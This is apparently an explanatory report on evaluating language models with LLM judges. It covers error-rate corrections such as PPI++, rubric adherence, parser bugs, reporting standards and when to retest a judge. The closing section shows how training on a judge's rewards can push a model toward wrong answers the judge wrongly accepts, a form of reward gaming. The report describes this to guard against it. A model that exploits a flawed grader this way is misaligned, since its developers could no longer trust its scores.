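| PPI++ | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

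Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put it well behind Qwen, and correcting them with Qwen's rates more than doubled the false gap. The interval did not reflect this error because its calculation assumes that the same rates apply to both models. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma. This low value may be partly due to the set-up, which counted the judge as wrong when it rejected a correct answer letter because of poor reasoning.

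Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check is necessary, but corrected scores can still be wrong when it finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the difference in J for the same judge could have been due to chance, and the two models' true scores were only 0.3 points apart. Correcting with Qwen's rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

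A judge's error rates can also differ within one model's answers, for example between short and long ones. In their conference poster, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for each group, correcting each group's score and then averaging the corrected scores. This requires human labels for each group.

### When human labels alone are better

The correction needs human labels, which a designer could instead use to score the model directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two options in their ICML 2026 paper, assuming that people label the same number of answers in both cases and that the judge can grade an unlimited number.

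If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above 85.4% for the corrected judge to be more precise than human labels alone. At exactly 85.4%, it is as precise as human labels only when half of the answers are correct. At 90%, it is more precise when the true score is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, when the true score is between 6% and 94%. When the true score is close to 0% or 100%, human labels alone are already precise because nearly all of them are the same.

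Whether a judge meets the condition depends on the task as well as the judge. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met it, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Chatbot Arena verdicts are matters of preference, on which people also disagree. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1 mini met the condition.

PPI++, the method in the last row of the biology table, combines both sources. It starts from the human score on a labelled sample of the model's answers and adjusts it:

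t = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample).

Suppose people find 60% of 200 sampled answers correct, and the judge passes 90.0% of the sample but 87.6% of all the answers. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the correction multiplies the 2.4-point gap by a weight λ and subtracts the result from 60%. For the judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the best λ is about 0.46, which gives a corrected estimate of 60% − 0.46 × 2.4 points, or 58.9%. The best λ approaches zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge doesn't make the estimate worse. But this judge can narrow the margin of error by only about 5%, whereas one with a TPR and a TNR of 95% can more than halve it.

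PPI++ was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, though it overstated Gemma's lead in biology. The judge was so weak there that the estimate depended mainly on the labelled sample, which was probably unrepresentative. Lee and colleagues object that the basic version of PPI++ is biased when the share of correct answers differs between the sample and the full set. Their own correction avoids this bias but requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both. A fresh random sample of each model's answers meets both conditions, so it is the safest choice when the budget allows.

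All these methods treat the human labels as correct. But Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that criteria often have several valid interpretations, so more than one rating can be reasonable. This matters little for word counts, but when a judge rates tone or helpfulness, some of its "errors" may be reasonable ratings.

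### Whether the verdict follows the rubric

A judge that scores several criteria and gives an overall verdict may not base the verdict on those scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

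The team looked for the formula that best predicts the overall verdict o from the judge's own criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error.

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever version fitted better. The unexplained share of the variation is the average squared error divided by the variance of the verdicts. For instance, if the average squared error is 0.6 and the variance is 1.5, 40% of the variation is unexplained.

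| Judge | Reasoning | Variation not explained by the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | – | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B | on | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B | off | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | on | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | off | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that these judges, all old by now, didn't follow their rubric, but the figures probably overstate the problem. The prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so even a judge that followed the rubric would have weighted the criteria differently for a poem and a program, which a single formula can't capture. Also, when the software couldn't read a verdict, it recorded "no preference", which added variation unrelated to the rubric.

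A low unexplained share doesn't prove that a judge is good either. A judge could form a general impression and then give every criterion a matching score, and the formula would fit almost perfectly. The study found signs of this, since the rankings of models on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. Better models may be better at everything, but it is odd for the rankings on conciseness and completeness to agree so closely.

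Planted errors can distinguish between these explanations. If a designer changes one figure in an otherwise good answer, the correctness score should fall, the style score should stay the same, and the overall score should fall by an amount that matches the weight given to correctness. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo took no points off for 124 reasoning errors, even though its written explanation mentioned a mistake in 47 of those cases.

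A designer can avoid the problem by having the judge score only the criteria and a program calculate the overall verdict with fixed weights. The verdict then always follows the rubric, although the judge's scores can still be wrong.

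## What to report about a judge's errors

Different judges can give the same answers very different scores. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable. The share that judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly every response the same score. Only one worker rated each response, but workers' random mistakes can hardly explain so wide a range.

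Developers often choose a judge by how well it ranks answers in the same order as people do, but this doesn't show whether the judge accepts too many responses. Claude Opus 4.7 and a specially trained Qwen model matched the workers' order on 59.5% and 59.6% of pairs, yet the Qwen model found about 90% of the responses acceptable. A judge can also come close to the workers' average score and still accept too many responses. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points too high on a nine-point scale, but it accepted 78.4% of the responses because its scores clustered near the pass mark.

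### The reporting list

A reader needs the following information to interpret a judged score:

- the judge's exact model and version, and the dates on which it ran
- its reasoning setting and the number of runs per answer
- the full prompt, including the rubric and the rule that turns verdicts into a score
- any tools, such as web search
- which criteria came with a reference answer
- which criteria a program checked, and how it defined what it counted
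- the TPR and TNR for each kind of error, with 95% intervals
- the human-labelled sample: its size, how the team drew it, whose answers it contains and how far the labellers agreed
- the date of the last test

The error rates, the labelled sample and the test date show how far to trust the score. The other items let someone else repeat the grading and notice when something has changed. Both error rates are necessary, so auditing only rejected answers, as *Humanity's First Exam* did, is not enough.

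### A filled-in example

GardenDesk is an invented benchmark of 3,000 gardening questions. An answer must stay within a word limit, give correct quantities (such as how many bags of compost a flower bed needs) and make no false claims about plants. The models, people and figures in this report card are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answers graded | 3,000 by the model Sprout 4, one per question |
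| Judge | Assessor 2.1, release of 3 October 2026, run on 5 and 6 November 2026 |
| Reasoning and runs | High effort, one run per criterion |
| Prompt | Version 4, one criterion at a time, full text in the appendix |
| Tools | None |
| References | Correct quantities for every question, none for plant facts |
| Checked by program | Limit of 150 words, counting anything between spaces as a word: 91.4% passed |
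| Reading of verdicts | 5,964 of 6,000 at the first attempt, 36 after one repeat request, none unscored |
| Human labels | 300 random answers, two gardeners working independently, a third settling disagreements; kappa 0.86 for quantities and 0.68 for plant facts |
| Quantities: error rates | TPR 96% ± 3 (202 of 210), TNR 90% ± 6 (81 of 90) |
| Plant facts: error rates | TPR 92% ± 4 (207 of 225), TNR 60% ± 11 (45 of 75) |
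| Quantities: score | Judge's pass rate 72%, corrected score 71% ± 3 |
| Plant facts: score | Judge's pass rate 80%, corrected score 76% ± 4 |
| Planted errors | Caught 55 of 60 wrong quantities and 41 of 60 false plant facts |
| Last test | 12 November 2026 |
| Retest | New judge release, new candidate model, new subject or language, use as a training reward |

The corrected scores come from PPI++, which combines human labels with the judge's verdicts. The 300 human labels alone would give a margin of about 5 points for either criterion. Adding the judge's verdicts reduces this to 3 points for quantities but only to 4 for plant facts, where the judge accepted two in five wrong answers. That error rate makes the judge unreliable for filtering advice about which plants are poisonous, and a single accuracy figure for both criteria would have hidden the problem.

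### Agreement category by category

Few published evaluations report nearly everything on this list, but several report one part of it well. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) studied models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to sort 30,000 answers into categories of sound and faulty reasoning, then compared two LLM judges' labels on 600 answers. The judges agreed on 71.3% overall, but agreement varied greatly between categories.

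| Category | Agreement | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 90.3% | 227 |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 82.2% | 73 |
| Skipped steps or unjustified leaps | 80.6% | 155 |
| Sound reasoning from a false assumption | 38.8% | 85 |
| Continuing past the right intermediate answer | 7.7% | 13 |
| One early error carried through | 0.0% | 36 |

Publishing this breakdown, with the number of answers in each category, lets readers see which findings are weak. Oladri and colleagues marked the last two categories as less certain, but not the one with 38.8% agreement. The abstract gives no such warning either, although one of its main findings is about the last category. Before compression, early errors carried through made up 15.8% of Llama 3.2 3B's failures on wrongly answered questions, and after compression they made up almost none. Since the judges did not agree on a single such case,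 the drop may partly reflect how the judge separates one category from another.

Two human annotators agreed perfectly on this category in a sample of 300 answers. This shows that people can recognise such errors, but not that the judge can. The judge's agreement with the annotators in each category would be better evidence of the judge's ability.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports how well three judges agreed on each of its metrics. It singles out noise sensitivity as particularly unreliable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The judges agreed no better on the order of the answers than on the scores, so differences in strictness alone don't explain their disagreement.

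### How each verdict came about

In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested what language models know about the English and Kiswahili that young children learn to read. For each answer, they recorded whether the verdict came from a text pattern, the panel of judges or a fallback judge, or whether the answer went unscored. They used text patterns to score multiple-choice answers, and the fallback judge for those the patterns couldn't parse.

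This record matters because the way unreadable answers are treated can raise or lower a score. The patterns failed on 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 137 English answers, and the fallback judge marked all 34 correct. The model scored 94.2%, but would have scored 69.3% if unreadable answers had counted as wrong. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only 15 of the 40 recovered answers were correct, and leaving out all 40 would have raised its score from 48.9% to 53.6%.

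For short answers, Lelièvre and colleagues name their three judges, publish the prompt and report how often the judges agreed. All three gave the same verdict on 97.0% of the Kiswahili answers and 92.1% of the English ones. The researchers also checked whether each judge favoured models from its own company and found no meaningful effect.

However, none of the team's four checks on the scoring compares the verdicts with human ones, so the TPR and TNR are unknown. Agreement between judges can't reveal an error that comes from the answer key. During development, the team noticed many models giving a valid synonym that was missing from the list of accepted answers. The prompt told the judges not to accept synonyms, so three judges that followed it would all have rejected a correct answer.

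### Checking for impossible results

The totals alone can sometimes reveal errors in the software that reads the judge's verdicts. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied how often small models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each answer correct, incorrect, retracted or unclear.

The first graded run recorded 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and none in the other two categories, with 100% accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model's initial trivia answers. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read wrong answers in the transcripts. Their program had searched each verdict for "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains that word. They fixed the program by making it match whole words and test for "INCORRECT" first. Because they had stored the answers separately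 from the verdicts, regrading took minutes.

Aamir and Bin Adil describe the fault, its cause and the general rule, which makes the disclosure useful to others. They audited the judge by hand and acknowledge that they didn't compare it with a full set of human labels.

An evaluation team can run several quick checks before trusting any scores:

- Give the parser every allowed label and a few malformed ones. This would have caught the "INCORRECT" bug before the first run.
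- Count each label for each model and criterion, and investigate any zero where such cases are known to exist.
- Look for a judge that gives almost everything the same score.
- Count the unreadable, repeated and fallback verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats these as part of a judge's reliability.

A judge that gives most pairs tied scores can look better than it is if its accuracy is measured only on the pairs it decides. In Lyu and Thompson's data, Llama 3.3 70B gave different scores to the two responses in only 5.1% of the pairs where workers preferred one. It was right on 63.1% of the pairs it decided, but its accuracy across all the pairs was only 50.7% if each tie counts as half a point. Reports should therefore give the share of pairs that the judge decided as well as its accuracy on them.

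Totals reveal only large parser faults, so a parser that misreads 3% of the verdicts still produces plausible totals. Comparing 100 randomly chosen replies with the labels the parser extracted gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

### Human agreement and answer length

*NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a research assistant for engineers who run language models. Two LLM judges scored the answers, and another grader settled large disagreements. The paper reports how closely people agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.79) and how closely the judges agreed with people (0.77). The human figure is a useful reference point because a judge can hardly be expected to match people much better than they match one another.

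The correlation between score and answer length was weak, at 0.19. When a statistical model estimated what each system would have scored if its answers had all been 1,240 words long, the scores changed by less than 0.01 and the ranking stayed the same. Few evaluations report both the size of a possible bias and its effect on the result.

The human sample had only 36 answers from two of the systems, about a dozen for each of the three types of task. The judges are described only as coming from different model families, so nobody can repeat the grading exactly or tell whether a later version behaves differently. An alpha also doesn't show whether the judges were too lenient or too strict.

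### Reporting standards from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed standard is *LLJ Cards* by Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), a set of 45 questions about a judge's purpose, criteria, development, set-up and evaluation. Lyu and Thompson propose a shorter, six-item standard for evaluations that average a judge's scores. The table compares both with the reporting list above.

| Item | Chehbouni and colleagues | Lyu and Thompson |
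|---|---|---|
| Model, version and date of use | Yes | No |
| Reasoning setting | Only as part of the model's settings | No |
| Full prompt | Yes | No |
| Tools | No | No |
| Reference answers | Yes | No |
| Criteria checked by a program | No | No |
| TPR and TNR for each kind of error | Partly: metrics and results for subgroups | Partly: average bias and pass rates |
| Intervals | Statistical analysis where appropriate | Yes |
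| Human labels | Partly: how the test set was made | Yes, including their reliability |
| Date of last test | Partly: plans for maintenance | No |

The two standards complement each other, but a team could follow both without revealing how many wrong answers its judge accepts. Both contain useful items that the list lacks. Chehbouni and colleagues ask what harm a wrong result could do. Lyu and Thompson ask for comparisons with simple programs, which can perform almost as well as a judge. In their study, a formula based only on the words in a response, fitted to 36,649 worker ratings, matched the workers' order in 64.3% of pairs, compared with 65.8% for the best judge with nearly complete results.

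Answering 45 questions takes time, and many of them concern the whole evaluation rather than the judge's errors. A one-page card for each score, supported by a longer document, is probably more realistic for routine use.

Standards for particular fields give less guidance on judges. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical evidence reviews, followed two medical reporting guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART. Neither has a specific item for automated judges, so the benchmark's report describes the judge model, its prompt and the agreement between judges separately. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends publishing the prompts of models that help with an evaluation. For search systems, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommends reporting the model version, prompts and settings, and using the same judge set-up for every system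 in a comparison.

### When to retest a judge

Error rates apply to a particular judge and a particular kind of answer, and either can change. Retesting the judge on a fixed set of planted errors shows whether it has changed, but only newly labelled answers can show whether the candidates now make mistakes that the judge is worse at detecting.

Chehbouni and colleagues warn that providers may update or withdraw models without notice, so teams should rerun the fixed set regularly even if the model's name stays the same. When a team changes judges, it should also regrade some old answers with the new one. If a product's score rises from 71% to 75% after the change, but the new judge scores the old answers at 74%, only one of the four points reflects better answers.

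Judges tend to miss more of a stronger model's mistakes, as in the mathematics tests described earlier. Lyu and Thompson also cite a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, using it can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A team should therefore label a new sample whenever it adds a clearly better model.

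**A new domain or language.** *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight didn't check the judge, and two checked only whether it was consistent. Others checked it in only some of the languages. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where such judges are best established. Studies that tested other languages often found that judges agreed less with people, for instance in Bengali and Odia.

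**Use as a training reward.** Training rewards a model for every answer the judge accepts, including wrong ones. Suppose the judge rejects nine in ten of the wrong answers in a group that makes up 90% of the model's wrong answers, and accepts all of the other 10%. The judge's TNR is then 81%. Suppose developers then train the model only on accepted answers, and its new wrong answers have the same mix as the wrong ones in that training set. The kind that the judge always accepts now makes up 53% of the model's wrong answers, and the TNR falls to 43%. After a second round, these figures are 92% and 7%, although the judge hasn't changed.

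Real training is less direct, and it should also make wrong answers rarer. But the example shows why a test from before training is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy afterwards. Retesting the judge on the fixed set of planted errors would not reveal the problem either, because it would catch as many as before. During training, people should regularly label a random sample of the answers that the judge has just accepted, and developers should not use those labels in the reward.
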